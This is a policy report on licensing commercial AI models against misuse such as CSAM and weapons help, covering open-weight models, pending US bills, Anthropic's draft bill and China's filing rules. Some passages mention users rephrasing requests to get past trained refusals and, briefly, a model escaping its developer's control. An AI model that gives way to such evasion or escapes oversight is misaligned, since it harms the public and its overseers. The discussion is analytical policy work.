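# Licensing commercial AI models for safety, and the problem of open-weight models

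## What it means to license an AI model, and what open weights change

AI model licensing is a proposed form of regulation in which a company would need a public authority's permission to release a model, sell it or use it in business. The authority would set conditions and could refuse, suspend or withdraw permission. Where the aim is to prevent misuse, the main condition would be that the model resists attempts to get its help with serious crimes, such as producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which includes AI-generated images) or making a biological or chemical weapon. Drug makers, banks and airlines already work under similar arrangements. AI adds a difficulty that those industries mostly lack, because anyone can download some capable models from the internet and run them privately, without dealing with the company that made them or a regulator.

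### A licence and the measures that resemble it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives an early and detailed account of AI licensing. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The paper contrasts licensing with letting companies act and fining them afterwards if they break the rules. Under a licence, the developer (the organisation that trains the model) has to satisfy the authority before release. In licensed industries, the paper notes, a company generally needs permission to begin, reports to the government regularly and follows rules that make the activity safer. The paper's closest parallel is the pharmaceutical industry, where a manufacturer can sell a drug only after proper testing. A licence can cover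 an activity, such as the release of one particular model, or the company as a whole.

In software, "licence" also means the copyright licence or contract that a developer usually attaches to a published model, setting out what users may do with it. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes the usual terms: permission to download, run and modify the model, often with limits on commercial use or volume, a list of unacceptable uses, and sometimes a ban on using the model's output to train a competitor. The developer writes these terms and is responsible for enforcing them. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A government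 licence binds the developer as well as the people downstream, and because it rests on public law, a breach can bring official penalties.

Registration is a weaker duty than licensing. A company that registers tells the authority that it exists and what it is building, and the authority records this without having to decide anything. Proposals often blur the two. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law whose section on licensing would have companies "register with an independent oversight body" (Office of Senator Blumenthal). Their scheme goes beyond registration because it also makes the licence conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting.

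In certification, an outside body or the company itself attests that a model meets some standard. The company can still sell an uncertified model, though customers may prefer a certified one. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that voluntary certification would be enough for frontier models, but they regard it as useful groundwork because regulators often build on standards that industry has already tried.

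California, New York and Illinois have enacted AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require a developer to publish its plan for managing severe risks and to tell the state when something goes wrong, within 72 hours in New York's case, but they do not require permission to release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of such laws, notes that California leaves outside audits optional and requires a developer only to disclose whether it used one. A company could therefore comply by disclosing that it had no audit. Illinois makes outside evaluation compulsory, which brings its law closer to licensing, but a developer there still does not need an official's consent.

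Liability applies after harm has happened, when a victim or a public prosecutor goes to court. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes the appeal of licensing largely to the limits of liability, since some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that a remedy afterwards comes too late. That reasoning fits a weapon attack better than some other kinds of misuse. Blumenthal and Hawley combined licensing with liability. They placed AI-generated CSAM under legal accountability, as a harm for Congress to prohibit directly, and did not include it among their conditions for a licence.

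### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly signals pass from one artificial neuron to the next, and so how the model turns a request into an answer. They start out random, and training adjusts them using enormous amounts of data until the model can write software or pass an exam. The weights can be stored as an ordinary file, and anyone who has the file can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

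Far more people can afford to misuse a capable AI model than to build one. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that creating the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost vastly less. They added that frontier models of the time seldom ran on consumer hardware, though some impressive smaller models ran on portable devices.

A developer can offer a model in two ways. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its servers, and users send requests through a website, app or programming interface and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but according to Cooley, open-source software generally comes with standard, well-understood permissions to use, change and share it, while an open-weight model may come with restrictive terms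 written by its developer.

The two forms mix in practice. Many deployers, the businesses that build products on a model, pay another company to run an open-weight model for them. Such a company is an intermediary, a business between a model and its user, as are download sites, cloud providers, app stores and payment companies. The same weights may therefore reach one person through a service with rules and customer records, and another as a downloaded file without either.

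Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning has many ordinary uses. A researcher might fine-tune a language model on labelled examples of propaganda to help it detect more. It is also cheap compared with training a model from scratch. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Later research suggested that the result, Alpaca, was less capable than ChatGPT. The team took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed available. Companies that host their models also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines, where they can inspect the work and refuse to do it.

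### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with misuse. Hosted services usually rely on several, most of which are part of the service, not the model.

| Safeguard | In a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Travel with the weights, but the user can try to alter them |
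| Input and output filters | Separate software scans requests and answers and blocks some of them | Absent unless the new operator installs some |
| Identity checks | The company asks who a customer is before giving access | The file runs for anyone who holds it |
| Monitoring | The company looks for signs of misuse across a user's requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The company shuts out a user it has caught | There is no account to close |

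Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the downloaded weights. A separate technical literature covers how long they last against someone who fully controls the weights. Refusals are imperfect even in hosted models. Anderljung and colleagues describe users who find wordings that get around them, which is one reason for the other safeguards.

Another reason is that a single request often reveals little about the user's intent. Altering a photograph of a person can be harassment or part of an art project that the person agreed to, and the model may receive much the same instruction either way. A company that knows its customer and can see earlier requests has more to judge by, but it loses that context when people download the model and run it themselves. When somebody discovers a new way to misuse a hosted model, the company can also change the model or its filters for every user at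 once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the earlier one keeps working wherever people have saved it.

Whoever runs the model can rebuild the missing layers. Cooley advises companies running their own models that they become responsible for access control, usage monitoring and content safeguards. A hospital or a bank has its own reasons to take that advice, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it does not.

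### How licensing entered the debate

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, as Fortune (2025) recounts. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes him suggesting that the agency could "take that license away" from a company that fell short. The law firm Pillsbury listed senators of both parties among the supporters of a federal AI agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

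*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose main contributors included OpenAI staff, followed in July and was more cautious than the mood of the hearing. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they worried that regulation can entrench leading companies. Blumenthal and Hawley went further in September. Their framework covered "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best) and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The oversight body would have had the power to audit applicants.

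The idea then lost favour in Washington, where Altman called prior government approval of models "disastrous" in May 2025 (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). It returned in 2026, when Senate negotiators sought to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Open weights were part of the discussion from the beginning. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, wanted licensing partly so that the government could stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but they thought it prudent to hold back potentially dangerous frontier capabilities until safe deployment was feasible. A release licence could in principle cover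 developers that plan to publish their weights as well as those that plan to host them. Licensing is harder to apply to a model that is already public, or one that a developer publishes from a country with no such rule.

### The objection from open weights

That case gives rise to the main argument against licensing as a defence against misuse:

1. The weights of capable models are already public.
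2. Nobody can recall them.
3. People bent on misuse will not seek a licence, or confine themselves to models that have one.
4. Therefore licensing does not reduce misuse.

In support of the opening premise, Anderljung and colleagues point out that once a developer releases a model openly, any internet user with adequate computing resources can copy and use it. Misuse can follow quickly. Nvidia openly released StyleGAN, which generates realistic human faces, in February 2019, and by the end of that year researchers had found fake social media accounts using its pictures. Capabilities that are first developed privately can also become public. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and two years later another group had built and openly released a system of similar ability. Still, the premise depends on what "capable" means.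 A public model that draws convincing pictures matters a great deal for CSAM but very little for weapons, so the premise may hold for some kinds of misuse and not others.

The second premise is hard to dispute where copies have spread. An authority that withdraws the licence of a hosted model can expect the company to switch it off. If it withdraws the licence of an open-weight model, the developer can take down its download page, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. Copies can spread even when the developer has not made the weights public. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it had approved individually, but the weights leaked.

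Anderljung and colleagues are blunt about the third premise. They count criminals and hostile governments as "unregulable actors", in contrast to companies that a regulator can find and fine. A determined and competent offender is unregulable almost by definition. But some people who misuse AI act on impulse, with whatever app is already on their phone, and might not look for another.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a person can get round a licence. The conclusion that licensing does not reduce misuse also requires that blocked users actually switch to unlicensed models, which is called displacement, and that those models serve them about as well. How well a model serves them depends on its uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it.

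The argument therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether licensed companies would comply and whether an authority could tell. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was in its infancy and that leading developers were still discovering safety problems after release. The second question is whether unlicensed models would undo whatever the licensed companies achieved. A company might comply in full while its worst users switched to unlicensed models. A licence could also fail even without open-weight models if the safeguards it required did not work. Tests on the licensed models can settle much of the first question. The second also depends on what open-weight models can do and on how people behave when a service refuses them.

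## What a licence would require and who would need one

Whether companies would comply with a licence depends on what it would require, and for years the proposals were vague about that. By the first week of December 2026, the US Congress had three detailed schemes to consider, none of which is law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. The service also carried a news release in which Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July.

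*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Only MONITOR is a licensing scheme in the strict sense, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. It would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does informally, which Conner (2026) calls de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*.

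A dash in the table means that Hashim and colleagues give no detail on that point. Entries marked "July" come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it that month. Trahan's revision may differ on these entries.

| Part | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme controls | Release of advanced models | Internal use and release of frontier models | Frontier developers and their models |
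| Threshold | – | – | 10²⁶ training operations, then company size (July) |
| Safety standard | – | Government sets binding standards | No binding federal standards |
| Evidence | Independent evaluation | Government tests | Independent assessment of the company's own safety framework (July) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
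| Decision | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release | Government can block dangerous models |
| Duties after release | – | Incident reporting; human oversight at levels the regulator sets | Yearly outside audit (July) |
| Suspension and penalties | – | Emergency halting orders, civil penalties, liability to third parties | – |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

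### The licence holder and the threshold

A licence can cover a company, a model or a use. A company licence works like a bank's. The authority examines the company's management, security and records, and the company can then release models without seeking approval for each one. A model licence works more like a drug approval, which leaves open whether each new version needs its own. A use licence would go to whoever uses a model for a sensitive purpose, such as tutoring children, so the same model could be lawful in one product and unlawful in another.

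When assessing the risk of misuse, an authority that licensed a model's weights alone could consider only the refusals trained into the model, while one that licensed a hosted service could also consider the safeguards around it. The same model might therefore qualify for a licence as a hosted service but not as a download.

Whether a developer has to apply depends on a threshold. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer's duties increase with its revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and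 spent at least $10 billion, and must also be assessed by a licensed verifier.

The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Training methods improve, so a developer may eventually produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation. If that model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the scheme would no longer cover the developer, and only Congress could bring it back in.

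### The safety standard and the evidence for it

The July text's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, and it sets no pass mark. A very useful model could therefore pass while carrying more risk than a mediocre one that failed. The developer's own framework also sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under SAFE, the government would set the standards instead. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups called binding standards set by the government part of the minimum they expected from any federal law.

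A government that writes a standard for misuse has to decide how persistent an attacker to assume. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of every 100 disguised requests for help with a weapon. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If the service closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%. These figures are rough, because real attempts are not independent and a banned user can open another account. Still, a licence condition of "99% refusals" would treat the two services as equally safe. A better condition would specify the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts, and would require tests of the whole service.

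The applicant then has to prove that it meets the standard, using the results of attacks on the model or records of how the company manages risk. FRONTIER's verifiers would look mostly at the company: its framework, governance, monitoring and response to the risks it finds. Records are easier to audit than a model's behaviour, but a company whose records show that it followed its plan can still have a poor plan.

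The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods nobody has developed yet. The same objection applies to a licence based on test results. Until good tests exist, an authority can either refuse everyone or grant licences on weak evidence. Under SAFE, most measures would start only after 18 months, which gives evaluators some time to build tests, but Hashim and colleagues complain that this leaves a long gap at the current pace of AI development.

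The bills also differ on who should do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff favoured independent monitors working inside AI companies. SAFE comes closest to that, with government evaluators on the premises who would see a model before the company used it internally and would not depend on the company for their fees. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside organisations, which can hire specialists more easily than a government department but need rules to keep them independent.

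### The decision, and Anthropic's alternative

If the authority has not acted, a model stays off the market under MONITOR but can be released under a scheme that only gives the government power to block. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because an order issued after release cannot recall copies already downloaded.

A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would make blocking a model harder than any of the three would. Anthropic circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,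 a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would then have to petition a federal court for a blocking order and make its own detailed case. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

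Evaluators could certify themselves, and AI companies could pay them so long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, while the bill would override state laws such as California's. Hashim does consider the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. After the criticism, the company said it would rewrite the language on state law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

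### Duties after release

If oversight ended when a licence was granted, it would miss new attacks and later changes to the model. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a new risk assessment for "substantial modifications", which include opening a model to fine-tuning and releasing its weights. A company whose hosted model had met the rules would therefore have to reassess the risk before releasing the weights. The text also counts theft or unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one has misused them.

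SAFE would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, well before the bill's other measures. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This liability rule fits cases where an AI agent breaks into a computer system on its own better than cases where a user deliberately asks for something criminal.

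### What these bills leave out

None of the three bills appears to make permission depend on safeguards against CSAM. The July text of FRONTIER limits catastrophic risk to incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It lists as causes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and a model that evades control. CSAM does not fit any of them. Hashim and colleagues mention no CSAM condition in MONITOR or SAFE, and both bills concern frontier or similarly advanced models. The original FRONTIER proposal seems to treat child safety as a separate subject, since it exempts state child-safety laws from its proposed override of state laws on frontier AI.

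A small image model would fall outside the July text. The model card of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image generator from 2022, lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip performs at most about 312 trillion operations a second in this kind of work, so training took at most 1.7 × 10²³ operations, about one six-hundredth of the threshold. Newer image models take more computation, but a developer could use several hundred times as much and stay below the threshold. A model that only makes images might also fall outside the text because a covered model must be general in its output.

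Most deployers would not be covered either. FRONTIER's duties fall on the company that trained the model, so a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on somebody else's model has none. Even a deployer that fine-tunes a frontier model would rarely spend the $1 billion on AI that triggers the main duties.

Under the July text, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can find it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not rely on this exclusion by showing that a downloadable open-weight model already gives the same answer. It might still try that argument under another clause, which covers only weapons help that is "not publicly available" and does not define the phrase.

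### A rule that businesses may use only licensed models

Congress could go further and bar businesses from using any model without a licence. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, most models in commercial use would not have one, because their developers would not have needed to apply. The rule could either ban all of those models, including spam filters and speech recognition, or exempt them, which would leave the small image models that matter most for CSAM lawful.

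A usable rule would need at least one more tier, with a trigger other than computation. For image generators, the trigger could be what the model does, such as producing realistic pictures of people. Its licence conditions could be lighter than those for a frontier model and specific to the harm. This tier would cover many more companies, most of them small, so the authority would need a quick procedure for processing applications.

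With open-weight models, it is less clear who should apply for a licence. A foreign developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from American businesses and see no reason to apply. A deployer could apply instead, but it could describe only its own filters, customer checks and records, not how another company trained the model or secured the weights. A commercial-use rule would therefore probably work best with separate licences, one holding the developer responsible for the model where it can be, and another holding the deployer responsible for the service.

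Businesses also alter open-weight models. If every fine-tuned copy needed its own licence, a hospital that taught a model its medical vocabulary would have to apply again. But exempting all copies would let a company license a model that reliably refuses harmful requests and then train it to comply. FRONTIER's idea of a substantial modification offers a way to decide which copies need a new licence, but the regulator would have to specify which changes affect a model's resistance to misuse.

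### Why a company would comply

Economists usually analyse compliance as the economist Gary Becker did in 1968, by comparing what an offender gains with what it expects to lose. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance that the authority detects and proves the breach, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

The invented figures below apply this to two breaches over one year, with the same fine for each.

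| Breach | Gain | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a model without a licence | $20 million | 90% | $50 million | $45 million | Complying |
| Holding a licence but neglecting safeguards | $5 million | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Cheating |

The unlicensed seller has four times as much to gain, yet the fine deters it and not the company that neglects its safeguards. A seller has to advertise, so an inspector can check the products on the market against a public register. Competitors that paid for a licence also have a reason to report one that did not. Weak safeguards are much harder to detect because the product looks the same from outside, and an inspector has to attack it to find them. To deter neglect in this example, the authority would have to raise the fine above $100 million or the chance of detection above 10%.

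Licensing makes regulators more likely to catch weak safeguards, because every applicant must submit to testing and cannot lawfully sell its model without evidence that its safeguards work. Without prior approval, an authority with limited staff can inspect only a few companies and may miss those with weak safeguards. The benefit of licensing depends on how well the tests distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones.

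Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would require federal review of the most powerful AI systems and fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing. The effect of that fine would vary widely across the company sizes in FRONTIER. The smallest "large" developer has revenue of $50 million over three years, or about $46,000 a day, so the minimum fine would be roughly 22 times its revenue. A company with revenue of $5 billion over the same period takes in about $4.6 million a day, and the minimum fine would be about 22% of that. If the company's profit from the breach were higher than the fine, it could pay and continue. Suspending its licence would be a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose all its sales of the model, and that loss grows with the business.

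With daily fines, the total also depends on how many days of neglect the authority can prove. If the company that saves $5 million a year on safeguards neglects them for 300 days, it saves about $4.1 million. If inspectors can prove only the last ten days, the fine is $10 million, and the company complies only if it expects at least a 41% chance of detection. If its records prove all 300 days, the fine is $300 million, and a 1.4% chance is enough. A duty to keep test results and logs could therefore deter neglect as effectively as a much higher daily fine.

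The calculation assumes that the offender has money to lose and is in a country where the authority can collect it. It works poorly against a hobbyist who publishes an altered model for free. It also works less well against using an unlicensed model than against selling one, because a company that runs the model internally does not advertise it, and the authority may learn of it only from an employee or an audit.

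### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing argue that it would shield the biggest AI companies from competition. A fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm. A $5 million application would take 10% of $50 million in revenue but only 0.1% of $5 billion. Large companies can also influence the rules, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they have and benefit from it. Established AI companies have the experts a new authority would want to consult or hire, and their existing safety methods could easily become the required ones.

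Supporters of FRONTIER answer this objection by pointing to its thresholds. According to a statement from the Office of Congressman Obernolte, tying coverage to heavy AI spending spares smaller innovators from federal red tape. This largely meets the objection on cost, since few new companies have spent $1 billion, but it excludes small developers whatever their models can do. An authority that wanted to cover image generators would have to include small firms, which would revive the worry about competition. It could reduce the effect with revenue-based fees and free standard tests, but it could not exempt small developers completely without leaving much of the CSAM problem unaddressed.

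The companies' own record is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed prior approval two years later. Anthropic's draft would weaken the government's power to block models, which a company is unlikely to propose if it sees licensing mainly as a barrier against rivals. Hashim nevertheless reads the draft as a victory for the company's business interests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Capture can therefore produce rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep newcomers out. A licensing authority would have some protection against both if it published the reasons for its decisions, was funded by something other than the companies' voluntary payments, and restricted the movement of staff between it and the industry.

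### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

A prior restraint is a government order or permit requirement that stops speech before it happens. US courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the presumption is hard to overcome. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. The Court held that a censor must promptly go to court and prove that a film is unprotected, and that any restraint before the judge decides must be brief. If releasing an AI model is speech in the same sense, a scheme that makes the developer wait for approval and prove its model safe would be very hard to defend in court.

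The closest precedent on software favours the objection. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, which the government treated as a weapon that needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before more judges, but never reached a new decision because the government relaxed the rules. Another federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

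Defenders of licensing reply that weights differ from source code, which programmers read and discuss, because nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. Even for code, courts have separated what it expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order addressed the program's function. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A licence that depends on whether a model gives working help with a biological weapon looks more like a rule about function than one that depends on whether its answers are misleading or offensive.

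That reply is fairly strong for hosted models, where the licence governs the sale of a service. It is weaker for the publication of weights, which more closely resembles Bernstein's case, even though an order that comes after publication is useless. A condition requiring models to refuse certain topics may also be open to challenge, because a developer can present its choice of what a model will say as editorial judgement.

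The outcome could depend on procedure. MONITOR's approval requirement makes the applicant wait for permission, which *Freedman* restricts. Anthropic's draft comes much closer to what that ruling requires, because the government must go to court and carry the burden of proof. Safety advocates dislike this feature most, but it is also the draft's best legal protection. As a middle position, Congress could keep prior approval but limit it to defined and severe dangers, give the authority a short deadline to decide, and send every refusal straight to a judge. Existing case law does not settle whether that would be enough.

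### Regulating companies, or certifying through private bodies

Entity-based regulation applies to the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their proposal would cover companies based on features such as their spending on AI research, so a regulator would not have to decide which individual models are dangerous. Frequent model updates would then matter less, and the rules could cover security, internal use and incident handling. FRONTIER already works partly this way, since a developer's revenue and spending determine most of its duties. The drawback for misuse is that small developers can also cause widespread harm, for example by publishing an image model that many offenders use. And if a company closes after releasing its weights, the regulator has no one left to supervise.

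Private certification leaves the checking to specialist bodies. FRONTIER's July text would license these verifiers instead of models. An applicant would have to submit its proposed tests, its plan for correcting problems and its staff's qualifications, and show its independence from the AI industry. It would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, though it could keep the licence if it had found the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, defends this approach by arguing that good tests do not yet exist and that licensing verifiers would draw money and talent into inventing them. The work now falls to a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

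In principle, a regulator can address Bullock's worry about cheap and easy audits by revoking the licences of careless verifiers. In practice, this works best when failures are frequent enough to reveal which verifiers are careless. Leaks of weights and successful attacks on safeguards may happen often enough for that. But with a biological attack, the regulator would learn that a verifier had done poor work only after people had died.

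Voluntary certification depends on customers wanting it. A hospital may insist on a certified model because a bad one would hurt its patients and its reputation. But the victims of misuse are usually not part of the transaction, and a customer who wants to misuse a model would prefer an uncertified one.

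## Licensing in operation: China's filing rule and US control of releases

The closest things to a trial of AI licensing have taken place in China and the United States. Since August 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a government review before launch. The United States has no law requiring such a review, but in June 2026 its government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a third. China's rules concentrate on political and social content, and American officials were worried about cyberattacks, so neither government acted mainly because of CSAM or biological weapons.

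### How China files a service

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this category broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

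The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record. For generative AI, however, officials examine the service and can withhold the filing number it needs to open to the public. The procedure is therefore much closer to a licence than to simple registration. A company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests its training data, model and safeguards against a technical standard, or hires an outside laboratory to do so.
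2. It sends the results to the CAC office in its province, along with its user agreement, the instructions for its data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the service and may ask for changes.
4. The national CAC carries out its own review.
5. If the CAC accepts the application, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. The company must show users the model's name and number.

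An older rule separately requires the company to file a description of its algorithm.

Reviewers have considerable discretion. In 2024 an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that it had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear. It passed the second time, after a process that took months.

### The test and its pass marks

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the first detailed test standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept the main quotas and pass marks. Both are formally voluntary, but officials use them to judge applications, so applicants have little choice about following them.

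| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all listed risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
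| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, on which a cautious developer might otherwise block every answer.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the others cover commercial misconduct, individual rights, and the reliability of specialised services.

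The pass marks combine the results for different risks, so a model can fail badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted bank of questions that the model should refuse. It has 500 questions, including the minimum of 20 on violence and pornography, which the standard counts as a single risk. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those 20. The model could wrongly answer all 12, refuse the rest and score 96%, when the pass mark is 95%. An official trying out the service might notice the problem, but it would not show in the score. A licence meant to prevent CSAM would need a separate pass mark for CSAM.

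TC260-003 gives even less attention to weapons. It mentions biological and chemical weapons in a general passage on dangers companies should watch for, but requires no minimum number of questions about them. The pass marks are also based on answers to individual questions, so they do not measure how long a model would keep refusing if someone repeatedly rephrased a request.

### Building on another company's model

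TC260-003 also contained the closest existing rule to "businesses may use only licensed models". It required a company that built its service on another company's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) to choose one that had completed filing. GB/T 45654-2025 appears to omit this clause, but the CAC's procedures preserve much of its effect. A business whose product calls a filed model through a programming interface can register with the provincial office, which is quicker than filing. It then shows users that model's name and number. A business that uses an unfiled model generally has to complete the full filing procedure for its own service.

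China therefore now has something like separate licences for developers and deployers. The developer of a popular model does the expensive testing once, and hundreds of small businesses can then build on that model. This also gives developers a commercial reason to file, since business customers will prefer a model that spares them the longer review.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, so the rule is narrower than a ban on all commercial use of unlicensed models. It does not apply to a factory that uses an unfiled model to draft internal reports, or to a university that studies one. This exemption avoids much of the difficulty of detecting private use, but it also leaves untested in China whether a regulator could enforce a broader ban.

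### Filed services and enforcement

By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications. A year later the totals were 748 and 435. Registrations had grown faster than filings, which suggests that more businesses were building on models that had already passed. The totals do not show how demanding the review is, since they leave out submissions that failed or that companies abandoned.

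Most of the penalties officials have published against individual companies are light. In Chongqing in 2024, officials made one company suspend a website that offered generative AI without an assessment or filing. They gave another operator a warning and suspended its AI writing tool for 15 days because the tool had produced prohibited content.

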